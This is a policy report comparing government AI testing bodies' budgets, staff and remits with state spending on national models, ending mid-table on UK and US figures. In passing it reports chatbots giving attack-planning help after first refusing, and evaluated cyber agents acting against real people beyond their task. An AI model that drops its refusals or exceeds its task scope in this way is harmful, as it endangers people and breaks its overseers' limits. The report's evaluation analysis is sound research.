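# Measuring government capacity to test AI models against state spending on building them

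## What is being compared, and the rules for counting it

Since 2023 more than ten governments have set up public bodies to test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities and weak protections. Many of the same governments also pay to have AI models built at home. Comparing the two efforts is difficult because the testing bodies go by different names, sit in different ministries and do different amounts of work besides testing. This report compares the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union (as one member), Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. It also includes China, which is the hardest to measure because it has the least public data.

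### What an evaluation is

A model evaluation is a planned test in which evaluators give an AI model a set of tasks, record what it does and score the results. A dangerous-capability test measures whether the model could do serious harm, either when someone uses it for that purpose or when it acts on its own. A safeguard test measures how well the protections around the model, such as its refusal of certain requests, withstand attempts to get past them.

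The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' ability to carry out cyber attacks by giving hacking tasks to agents, which are models that can take many steps by themselves. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes runs in which the agent also had internet access, because a real attacker would have it. By running such tests on many models, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that lag had been six to ten months.

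One example of a safeguard test is the one that the US Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, ran on four popular chatbots. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), the chatbots refused at first but then supplied information for hypothetical attacks. This finding is about refusals and doesn't establish whether the information would have made an attacker more capable. Specialists use the term uplift for how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Uplift is hard enough to measure that the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still drafting guidance on it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 2027.

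Evaluators can take a test result to the developer, who may fix the fault before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Evaluators can also brief ministers and allied governments, which AISI lists among its main tasks. They can publish the result, or use what they learned to write guidance for other testers.

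### Where the bodies came from and how they differ

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces these institutes to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and later turned into the AI Safety Institute. The UK and the US both announced their institutes in November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. Japan followed in February 2024, and the EU launched its AI Office at about the same time. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. Canada and South Korea had announced plans by the time the Washington think tank CSIS published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study of the network that these bodies formed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

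The UK body, the US body and the network have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The UK body became the AI Security Institute. The US body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); the current administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India, the UAE and China are not members. Counting by name or by membership would miss part of the comparison set, so this report defines an evaluation body as a government organisation whose work includes testing AI models for dangerous capabilities or failing safeguards,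 whatever its official name.

The jobs still vary a good deal. Araujo and colleagues describe the UK, US and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. AISI mostly tests models and does research. It wants to inform technical standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not want to mandate requirements.

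CAISSI has a broader remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include working on guidelines and voluntary standards, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing adversaries' AI systems, following the state of international competition, and guarding against foreign regulation that the US considers burdensome. The EU AI Office is a regulator that also does testing. The essay *AI Safety Institutes*, on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the office can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

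The Emirati body is closer to a certifier. Open Innovation AI (2026), one of the companies behind it, announced a national laboratory that tests AI models, agents and applications against the country's cybersecurity policies. Systems that pass get a national certification mark, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first national lab to test and certify AI systems*.

The table names the body that counts for each member. High confidence means the body's own current pages describe its testing role. Medium means the evidence is second-hand or more than a year old. Low means the evidence amounts to an announcement, or no body clearly fits.

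| Member | Body counted | Where it sits | Work besides testing | Basis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Safety research, grants, technical advice | AISI; high |
| United States | CAISSI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Voluntary guidelines, studies of foreign AI | NIST; high |
| European Union | AI Office, through its AI safety unit | European Commission | Codes of practice, enforcement | Araujo and colleagues; medium |
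| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | Standards | Araujo and colleagues; medium |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory | Research | Network list from AISI; medium |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre | Research, guidance on testing whole systems | AISI; medium |
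| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, working through universities | Research | Government announcement, January 2025; low |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Federal government | Research, guidance on what evaluators should disclose | AISI; medium |
| United Arab Emirates | National AI Test and Validation Lab | Cyber Security Council, with private partners | Certification | Open Innovation AI; medium |
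| China | No single body | Coalitions of existing institutes | Not published | Araujo and colleagues; low |

Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience* describes a UAE laboratory that examines systems before government and private organisations deploy them. This can be long after the developer released the underlying model. The announcements mention hunting for vulnerabilities but not testing for hazards such as biological weapons knowledge, so the laboratory qualifies only on safeguards.

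Araujo and colleagues looked at a Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024 and found little government involvement, no Chinese-language website and no clear sign that the network had contributed to the projects on its English site. A second coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in 2025 and presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the institutes. Neither is clearly a government organisation that tests models, though some of their member institutes may well be.

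### Why set testing against the cost of national models

A national model programme is state-funded work to train or adapt a general-purpose AI model in, or for, the country. This includes training a model from scratch and adapting someone else's openly released model to national languages or government use.

One reason to compare spending on testing with spending on building is that a government that pays for a model has some duty to know what the model can do. A legislature that funds building should also be able to see how much goes to testing. Both activities need similar engineers, who are scarce, and they can need the same scarce computers. AISI, for example, has priority access to the UK's public AI computers, which researchers building models also want. The comparison is also practical, because a ratio of two sums in one currency needs no exchange rate and can be used to compare Singapore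 with the United States.

CSIS also argues that testing builds the trust that adoption depends on, just as good brakes let people drive faster. If so, spending on tests helps spending on models pay off. But the study offers only thin support for this argument, namely the analogy and a remark by the then director of the US institute.

The main doubt is that evaluation bodies spend much of their effort on other countries' models. AISI's cyber comparison measured two Chinese models, and NIST lists work on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, among CAISI's recent news. AISI's testing before release depends on American developers, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a threat to that testing when two of them looked likely to hold new models back. A country with no national model still has citizens and hospitals that use foreign ones, and a country that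 funds a modest model for its own languages may have little to fear from that model. Spending on testing shows how well a state can see the risks it is exposed to, while spending on models shows how much it will pay for a model of its own.

The capacity ratio, meaning yearly spending on evaluation divided by yearly state spending on national models, cannot show whether a government tests enough. Suppose a country spends 10 million on testing and 100 million on models, then halves its spending on models. Its ratio doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but its evaluators can do no more than before. The ratio does show how a government divides its public money between building and checking models, which is useful as long as the absolute figures appear next to it. Where evidence exists, it is also worth recording whether the evaluation body has ever tested the national model, since that is the one clear link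 between the two sums.

### From inputs to outcomes

Evaluation capacity is what a government can test, how well and how soon, given its money, people, computing power, access and legal powers. A government body uses inputs (budget, technical staff and computing power) to work on the models it can access. That work produces outputs (completed tests, reported vulnerabilities, published results and guidance), which may then lead to outcomes, meaning prevented harm.

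Each link can fail even when the one before it holds. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and was able to resume most of its work by 1 October. None of this would appear in a budget table for those weeks. Inputs can also change while the budget stays the same. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials, which could matter a lot or very little, depending on what they did there.

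Nobody can yet directly measure the last link, from outputs to harm avoided. The dozens of vulnerabilities AISI has found are an output. To estimate the harm avoided, one would have to know whether the developer would have found the same flaws unaided, whether anyone would have exploited them, and whether that person would have switched to another model. The worst harms are also rare, so a year without one is weak evidence of good testing. CSIS compares the institutes to the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. The comparison fits the testing but not the measurement, because road deaths happen every year and governments count them. Even the number of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret, since a high count may reflect skilled testers or badly protected models.

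### Counting rules

Bodies at the edge of the definition cause most of the trouble, and the following rules settle them.

- Cyber agencies stay out unless they run a standing programme of AI model tests. The UAE laboratory is in, and the rest of the Cyber Security Council's work is out. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is out, although it helped AISI.
- Defence and intelligence laboratories stay out, because their figures are mostly secret. CAISSI works with the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies, so this rule understates US capacity, perhaps by a lot, and it probably does the same for China.
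- Standards offices count only for the unit that tests for danger. CAISSI is in and NIST as a whole is out. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes as grading models' performance in selected areas, is out unless CAISSI's accounts include it.
- A university counts as an evaluation body only where the national government has given it that role, as in Singapore. Elsewhere, contract money to universities counts inside the budget of the body that pays it, and the university's researchers do not count as that body's staff.
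- Regional bodies stay out. New York's new centre at a state university has a remit to test frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), as Daws (2026), in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, reports, but it belongs to one US state. For the same reason France's institute does not add to the EU's figures.
- Auditors that test models once, such as the Government Accountability Office, stay out. So do proposals, among them one from MBRSG, a school of government in Dubai, for a UAE safety institute.

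If a body does a lot besides testing and publishes no breakdown of its spending, we count its whole budget and label it an upper limit. This rule affects the EU AI Office most.

The reference date is 5 December 2026. For staff and computing power, this report uses the latest counts available on that date. For money and published tests, it uses totals for the financial year that contains the date or, if that year has no figures, the most recent year that does. It converts multi-year sums to yearly averages, labels them as such, and lists one-off set-up money separately. This keeps different kinds of sums from being mixed, as they are in the overview table that Araujo and colleagues compiled in 2024, which lists a UK sum running to 2030 in the same column as a US sum for a single year and a set-up grant in Singapore. The report also labels each yearly sum as an allocation (money promised or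 budgeted) or outturn (money spent).

Every number is listed with its source and a confidence grade. High means the figure comes from the body's own accounts or current pages. Medium means it is an official figure more than a year old or comes from a credible second-hand report. Low means it comes from a single press report, a partner company's claim or an estimate. Entries without a figure read "not published". A zero appears only where a government has stated that it spends nothing or employs no one, because a missing figure for China or India is far more likely to mean that the government hasn't disclosed its spending or staff than that it has none.

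## Existing country comparisons and what they leave out

Many existing indexes compare countries on AI, but most measure something other than governments' capacity to test models. Puerta Pereira (2025) reviewed nine in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, and more have come out since. 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an index that scores 46 countries on 41 indicators. The indicators it mentions include venture capital, patents, computing power and open-source projects. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) is closer to the subject, with 17 indicators on government policy, five on civil society and 15 on the conditions that support responsible AI, but it covers AI governance in general.

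In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, assessed how ready countries are for the risks of frontier AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scored governments' AI policies. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranks countries by how much AI activity they have. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues explain the tool in detail in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024).

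| Comparison | Unit | Evidence | Scoring rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | A country, including its companies and universities | Public documents up to 31 August 2026 | Yes-or-no conditions, which place the country in one of five tiers on each indicator | 24 countries: all of the comparison set except the EU, of which it covers France, Germany and Italy |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | A jurisdiction's official AI policy documents | The text of those documents, up to 15 August 2026 | A graded scale for each sub-criterion | Eight jurisdictions: all of the comparison set except Canada and the UAE |
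| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | A country | Public statistics up to 2024 | A weighted index, with weights that users can change | 36 countries |

None of the three comparisons scores a government on how much money, staff or computing power it has for testing models. The World Internet Conference's comes closest, because it at least checks whether such resources exist.

### From yes-or-no answers to tiers

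The World Internet Conference assessment uses 130 conditions that each country either meets or doesn't, grouped into 22 indicators and six dimensions that range from institutions to international cooperation. The researchers searched laws, official websites, research papers and companies' documentation, and recorded the publisher, title, date and web address of the document behind each judgment. For conditions about implementation, a written rule alone didn't count, and they looked for a record of actual activity, generally since January 2024. A "no" means that they found no evidence in the places they searched, and they warn that the arrangement may still exist.

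Indicator 2.1, on safety research, shows how the tiers work. It has six conditions:

- **Institution:** the country has a national AI safety research institution, laboratory or programme.
- **Funding:** the government has dedicated funding for AI safety research.
- **Method:** the government or a national institution has published a way of assessing or classifying AI risks.
- **Report:** the government or a national institution has released a report on AI safety or risk since 2024.
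- **Domestic research:** any institution in the country has published AI safety research since 2024.
- **International work:** institutions in the country take part in international safety research or joint evaluations.

The tiers run from S, the highest, through A, B and C to D. The researchers give each country the highest tier whose requirements it meets. S requires an institution, funding, a method and a report. A requires an institution and a report, plus either funding or a method. B requires any one of an institution, a method or a report. Countries with only domestic research or international work get C, and all others get D.

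Because the grades don't add up points, a country whose government set up a very large fund for safety research would still get a D if it had nothing else on the list. Funding counts only once a country has both an institution and a report, and then it can raise the country by one tier.

Indicator 2.3 is the closest to evaluation capacity. It covers adversarial testing, also called red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Its four conditions are published red-team results for specific models, an arrangement for assessing safety before deployment or release, published test results for whole systems or agents, and official guidance on test methods.

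| Tier on indicator 2.3 | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Red-team results, system or agent results, and a pre-deployment arrangement |
| A | Red-team results and system or agent results; or system or agent results, a pre-deployment arrangement and guidance |
| B | Red-team results; or a pre-deployment arrangement with either system or agent results or guidance |
| C | Any one of system or agent results, a pre-deployment arrangement or guidance |
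| D | None of these |

The published results can come from any "domestic institution", and the sources for this indicator include companies' own model documentation and safety reports. A country can therefore reach tier A even if its government has never tested a model, as long as a local company has published red-team results and a test of an agent. That should be easy for the United States and China, which have so many developers. But a government body that tests a model before release and reports the flaws privately to the developer gets no credit for the results until someone publishes them. This is a serious problem for a study of governments, because it can make a country's tier too high or too low.

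### What the assessment found

The World Internet Conference treats tiers S and A together as "relatively stable arrangements". Fewer than 40% of the countries reach them on indicator 2.3, which means at most nine of the 24. About two-thirds reach them on setting standards and nearly half on safety research, but only about a fifth on the ability to restrict or withdraw AI systems. The researchers think progress on safety research and red teaming is uneven because both depend heavily on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. This is plausible, but their indicators don't measure team size or investment, so they can't be used to confirm it.

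The results by income group cover technical safety and evaluation as a whole (safety research, benchmarks, adversarial testing and deployment controls), not adversarial testing alone. The 13 high-income countries have the strongest foundations in research and evaluation. The eight upper-middle-income countries, including China, and the three poorer ones, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, have similar overall readiness, well below that of the high-income group. The three poorer countries are weaker than the upper-middle-income group in technical safety and evaluation, but that finding rests on only 12 judgments, covering four indicators in each country. Income groups also do little to distinguish the countries compared in this report, because the World Bank classes all of them except China and India as high-income.

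The researchers give each country a tier on each indicator but no total score. They warn readers not to use the results to rank countries or judge how well any of them governs AI. Converting the tiers to numbers and adding them up would ignore this warning and count some facts several times. For example, taking part in one joint international evaluation meets a condition under safety research, another under benchmarks and a third under international participation.

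The assessors' affiliations also matter. One of the three co-leads was a Cambridge researcher, but the writing group came from Chinese institutions. One of these, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has its own safety benchmark, and a home-grown benchmark helps a country on indicator 2.2. China's tiers may still be right, but the evidence for them is worth checking before relying on them.

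### Five testers or a hundred

The main limit of yes-or-no conditions is that they ignore size. Judging two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, by the conditions for indicators 2.1 and 2.3 illustrates this.

| Condition | Norland | Sudland | Answer for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institution | 5 technical staff | 100 technical staff | Yes |
| Dedicated funding | 1 million a year | 60 million a year | Yes |
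| Risk assessment method | One short framework | One detailed framework | Yes |
| Report since 2024 | 1 | 30 | Yes |
| Red-team results | 1 model | 40 models | Yes |
| Pre-deployment arrangement | Agreement with one local start-up | Agreements with five frontier developers | Yes |
| System or agent results | 1 agent | 15 agents | Yes |
| **Tier on 2.1 and 2.3** | **S and S** | **S and S** | |

If Sudland then dismissed half of its hundred testers, its tiers would stay the same. But if it kept them all and withdrew its risk framework for a rewrite, it would drop to A on safety research, below Norland. An analyst who tracked these tiers from year to year would record the withdrawn framework but miss the loss of fifty testers, which is the larger change.

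The rest of the assessment doesn't fill this gap. Under indicator 1.3, the researchers checked whether any dedicated budget for AI governance is public. Money for a national safety institute counts, as does money for governance work that involves no testing. A single dedicated post can satisfy the indicator's staffing condition. None of the 130 conditions concerns the number of testers or the computing power they can use.

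Yes-or-no conditions have several advantages. Two people who read the same document should usually reach the same answer, there are no currencies to convert, and a country that keeps its budgets secret can still be included. USOAP, the UN programme that audits states' oversight of aviation safety, also uses them. They work well for separating countries that have something from countries that have nothing, which was the important distinction in early 2023, before the first testing bodies existed. That distinction is less useful for the comparison set today, since nearly every member now has a body of some kind.

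Recording amounts instead of yes-or-no answers would take fairly little extra work. A researcher who answers "yes" to the budget question probably has the budget document open and can write down the sum, the year it covers, and whether it was allocated or actually spent. The same goes for staff numbers on an institute's website. The yes-or-no answer can stay in the table for countries that publish no amount.

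### Scores that leave resources out

Prabhakar and colleagues deliberately left resources out of their score because they wanted to judge policy. They score a jurisdiction's whole set of official documents, since a government's policy is usually spread across many documents with different kinds of force. A law may create a duty but leave the details to later rules, while voluntary guidance may describe good practice at length without any penalty for those who ignore it. Each sub-criterion has a scale that describes every grade, and they cite the provision that justifies each grade they give, so that critics can find the passage and disagree.

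Computing power, the economy and the workforce appear in separate tables as context. The argument is that none of these determines how good a country's rules are, and a richer country shouldn't score better on policy for being rich. That seems right for a study of policy, but a study of evaluation capacity needs to count people and computing power because they are a large part of what it measures. Prabhakar and colleagues themselves point out that a government with plenty of public computing power can support independent testing directly.

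The paper's context tables do include figures for spending and hardware. Singapore committed S$270 million to expand its National Supercomputing Centre and related training, and Japan's ABCI 3.0 computer has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. These figures describe facilities with many users. As the paper notes, the size of a machine doesn't show who may use it, so an analyst would need to find out how many hours the Japanese institute gets before counting Japan's chips as evaluation compute.

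A score based on documents could also favour a body with less capacity to test models. The UK's AISI, which has no regulatory powers, might well score lower than a regulator with a long statute and very few testers. Prabhakar and colleagues say they assess what policies provide on paper, not how well governments enforce them.

The Global AI Vibrancy Tool has the opposite bias, since it mostly counts activity. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, released in November 2025. Another update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The tool groups its indicators into eight pillars, including research, the economy, education and infrastructure. The Responsible AI pillar is the closest to testing, and the 2024 method paper describes it as based on the number of conference papers submitted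 on topics such as fairness, privacy and safety. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that these counts don't fully represent a country's work on responsible AI, and they gave the pillar a lower weight because the data are so limited. A government institute with a hundred testers would add to this pillar only by submitting papers. The Policy and Governance pillar tracks laws, national strategies and mentions of AI in legislatures, so it wouldn't capture the testing either.

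The UK came third in the 2024 edition, behind the United States and China. India was third in the next edition, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* (2025). This change in rank is not evidence about either country's testing. It is also hard to interpret as a measure of AI activity, because Stanford changed the indicators between editions.

In these comparisons, researchers tend to measure the AI industry in amounts but record AI governance only as present or absent. It is therefore harder to find out how many people a government employs to test models than how much venture capital the country attracts. Private investment and total computing power are also poor measures of what a state spends on a national model, which is the other half of the capacity ratio.

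A few comparisons cover the testing bodies themselves. The 2024 table by Araujo and colleagues is out of date, and its amounts cover different periods. An informal 2026 tally on veda.ng, a personal website, sensibly separates budgets, headcounts and legal powers. It is useful for leads, but each figure needs checking against an official source. Anyone who wants current amounts for the whole comparison set will have to collect them.

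### Collecting the missing figures with AI

Using a language model to find figures for country comparisons is risky because the model may invent a number and state it with confidence. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) describes a large test of this problem. Hung took about 2,990 values from a database of AI indicators, covering themes that include safety, security and regulation. He asked for each value in three different wordings, using four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. An automatic classifier sorted the 35,880 answers into five categories: accurate, confidently fabricated, honestly refused, vague, and misattributed. Many earlier studies had only marked answers right or wrong, so "I don't know" was grouped with an invented statistic.

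Hung also reviews earlier research linking a model's factual accuracy to how prominent a country is in its training text. If that holds for testing budgets, models are most likely to produce made-up figures for the countries where a comparison already has the biggest gaps. Hung could check the models' answers against the true values in his database, but no such database exists for evaluation budgets or staff. For several countries the true answer is "not published", and a made-up figure would replace that without anyone noticing.

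The test examined what four models from 2025 remember. A current model with web search should do better, although it can still attach a real link to a number that isn't on the page or mistake a five-year total for a yearly budget. The World Internet Conference assessment used software tools to organise its material but had people check the evidence behind each judgment. A similar rule would work for amounts. The model would have to supply the link and the exact sentence that contains the figure, and a person would open the page to confirm it. The entry would stay "not published" until then.

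## Budgets of evaluation bodies

Four different sums are cited as the budget of AISI, the UK's evaluation body: £100 million, about £50 million a year, £66 million a year and, since October 2026, an extra £120 million. They cover different periods, and the £100 million was for a different job. An analyst who converts them into one yearly figure will face most of the problems that arise with other countries.

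### Finding the official figure

Finding an evaluation body's budget starts with the department that funds it. In the UK, a spending review sets each department's totals for several years, the government requests the money from Parliament through yearly estimates, and the annual accounts record what the department spent. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* puts AI under the same heading as broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. That heading had £108 million for day-to-day spending and £238 million for capital, with no separate figure for AISI.

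The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, according to a table of its research budgets. DSIT's research spending counts as capital under UK budget rules, so an analyst who checked only day-to-day budgets could miss most of AISI's money.

| Figure | What it was for | Period | How to use it |
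|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | The Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's forerunner | From April 2023, yearly split not confirmed | List as set-up money |
| About £50m a year | Not traced to an official document | Unclear | Leave out |
| £66m | AISI's research budget | 2025/26 | Use for that year |
| £60m a year | AISI's research budget | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Use for 2026/27 |
| £240m | The same four years added together | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Don't add to the £60m |
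| £120m | Extra money for AISI | Not stated in the announcement | List separately |

When the government announced the £100 million in 2023, the taskforce's job included helping the UK build its own AI models as well as making them safe. Some of that money may therefore belong on the building side of the capacity ratio. The £50 million figure may be the £100 million spread over two years, but that's a guess.

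In June 2026 AISI's website advertised "£66m in funding per financial year", but DSIT had planned £60 million for the financial year that began in April. The website may have been out of date, or AISI may have had some money outside the research budget, which is all that DSIT's table covers.

The £240 million comes from the 2025 spending review, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. The yearly figure depends on how many years the money covers. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 but capital budgets up to 2029-30. Using the shorter period would mean dividing by three instead of four, which gives £80 million a year, a third too much.

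A flat £60 million also loses value to inflation. At 2% a year, the same sum in 2029/30 would buy about what £57 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations", so before October 2026 the plan was for AISI to stay about the same size.

### Planned and actual spending

All these sums are allocations. DSIT warned readers to treat its table as a guide because the department might move money between years, take it from programmes that underspent or cut work that wasn't delivering. The National Audit Office (2025) found that DSIT underspent its 2024-25 estimate by £735.5 million, roughly 5% of its budget.

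A department's average is weak evidence about a small unit inside it. Between the first and the revised budget for 2025-26, DSIT's total capital budget fell by 1.2%, but the part for corporate functions fell from £125 million to £22 million. This happened because DSIT finished its internal planning after Parliament had approved the first version. AISI's budget could change by much more than 5% without visibly affecting the department's total.

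The department's annual report and accounts is the place to look for AISI's actual spending. In the 2025–26 report (DSIT, 2026), the department's top official describes AISI's growth and the number of models it has tested, but doesn't say what this cost. AISI's actual spending remains unconfirmed, so the UK entry is the amount allocated.

### The extra £120 million

The Treasury announced the new funding on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes it as an "additional £120 million investment" for testing, research and technical standards, but does not specify the period it covers. A yearly breakdown, if there is one, should be in the chapters on policy decisions and government spending in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026).

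AISI's annual budget depends heavily on when it receives the extra money. Its allocation for 2026/27 stays at £60 million if none arrives before April 2027 and rises to £180 million if all of it does. If the money lasts until March 2030, AISI has £360 million over four years, an average of £90 million a year.

There is one weak clue to the period the £120 million covers. The Treasury's announcement includes £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs, and Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists an extra £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If both figures describe the same funding, it would last a little over two years, roughly from the Budget to the end of 2028/29. Spread over the same period, the £120 million would add about £50 million a year. This is too speculative to put in a table, so we use £60 million for 2026/27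 and list the £120 million separately.

Most of the rest of the package falls outside AISI's budget. Reuters put the total at around £600 million, so treating it all as spending on model testing would overstate AISI's share fivefold. The package includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Like the cyber agencies, the unit is not counted here unless it starts a standing programme of model tests.

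### The move out of the science department

In July 2026 the new government broke up DSIT and shared out its work. According to the official fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports a minister's statement that AISI would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and that the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, would go to the business department. The table of evaluation bodies earlier in this report lists AISI under DSIT, its former department, as AISI's website still did in October.

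AISI's move from DSIT to the Cabinet Office doesn't change what it does, but it can break the series of budget figures. Spending for 2026/27 may be split between two sets of accounts, with about four months under DSIT and eight under the Cabinet Office. An analyst who opens only the Cabinet Office's accounts could mistake those eight months for a full year. Departments often restate earlier years after a move like this, as DSIT did when it took over government cyber security in 2025, so the restated figures are the ones to use.

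Second, the public table could disappear. AISI's figures come from a list of research budgets written by DSIT, which no longer exists. The business department may leave AISI out of the next list.

Third, DSIT budgeted for corporate and running costs under a separate heading. If the Cabinet Office includes AISI's share of these costs in its budget, the figure will rise even if AISI hires no more testers. An analyst should check what the transferred sum includes before describing a change in the budget as growth or a cut.

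### Grants to other organisations

An evaluation body may pass some of its money to outside researchers. Grants for researchers' own projects can be valuable, but they add little to what the body itself can test in the same year, so they should be subtracted from its budget. Payments for tests the body has ordered should stay in. It is best to publish the figure both with and without grants.

AISI says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million in grants. That could include money from partners, and AISI doesn't give a yearly figure. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a £5 million Challenge Fund that offered up to £200,000 per project. The £15 million may already include this fund, so adding the two sums could count the same money twice.

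| Step for 2026/27 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Planned allocation | £60m |
| Grants, if £15m is spread over one to four years | £4m to £15m |
| Left for AISI's own work | £45m to £56m |
| The same in US dollars at the market rate | $60m to $75m |

The estimate is a range only because the timing of AISI's grant payments is unknown. If partners supply part of the £15 million, AISI keeps more of its budget for its own work.

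### Converting currencies

The dollar figures use the market rate Reuters published with its October story, $1 to £0.7472, which makes £60 million about $80 million. For a full comparison, the average rate over the financial year is better than one day's rate, because a currency can move several per cent in a few weeks.

A purchasing power parity (PPP) exchange rate is the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in each country. At an illustrative PPP rate of £0.70 to the dollar, £60 million would be worth $86 million, slightly more than at the market rate. The gap is much larger for India, where a sum in rupees is worth about four times as much at PPP rates as at market rates.

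An evaluation body pays rent and most salaries at local prices, so purchasing power parity (PPP) is the better rate for converting that part of its budget. The market exchange rate is better for chips and access to commercial models, which cost about the same everywhere. Suppose an Indian body has a budget of $2 million at market rates, split equally between staff and computing. Converting the whole budget at PPP gives $8 million. Converting only the staff half at PPP gives $4 million for staff and $1 million for computing, or $5 million in total. Even this may be too high, because AI engineers can often earn an international salary.

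Few governments publish such a split, so a table should show the sum in local currency and both conversions. The OECD and the World Bank publish PPP rates.

### The US figure

The US testing body began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now called CAISSI. The $10 million that people often give as its budget comes from the fiscal year 2024 spending agreement, in which Congress allowed NIST to use "up to" that amount to set up the institute, so NIST could have spent less.

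Later US figures are easy to misread, because a sum can appear in several documents before it becomes money:

- The president's budget request is a proposal. For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration asked for roughly $50 million more for AI work at NIST, including the institute.
- An authorisation bill can permit a programme and suggest a sum, but it usually provides no money, even if it passes.
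- A House or Senate spending bill shows what one committee or chamber wants, and the final agreement may differ.
- An enacted appropriation provides the money. It normally funds NIST's research account as a whole, so any sum for the centre tends to be in the explanatory statement that comes with the law.

Congress never passed a regular spending bill for fiscal 2025. It instead passed a full-year continuing resolution, which kept most accounts near their earlier level. Entering the $50 million request as that year's budget would therefore be wrong, and $10 million is only a reasonable guess.

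The table below gives no figure for the centre in fiscal 2026 or 2027 because none has been confirmed. Completing it would require the enacted law for each year, its explanatory statement and, ideally, NIST's spending plan. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, so December 2026 falls in fiscal 2027. If Congress has passed only a temporary measure for that year, the table should include a note to that effect.

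### The comparison set

In this table, "not confirmed" means that official accounts still need checking, so the figure may have been published. The governments of the EU, Singapore, India and Canada announced the sums listed for them between 2022 and 2024. These sums are graded low because they have not been checked against current budgets.

| Member | Sum and period | Yearly figure | Type | Confidence |
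|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60m for 2026/27, plus £120m with no stated period | £60m | Allocation, including grants | Medium |
| United States | Up to $10m for fiscal 2024; 2026 and 2027 not confirmed | Not confirmed | Ceiling on an allocation | Low |
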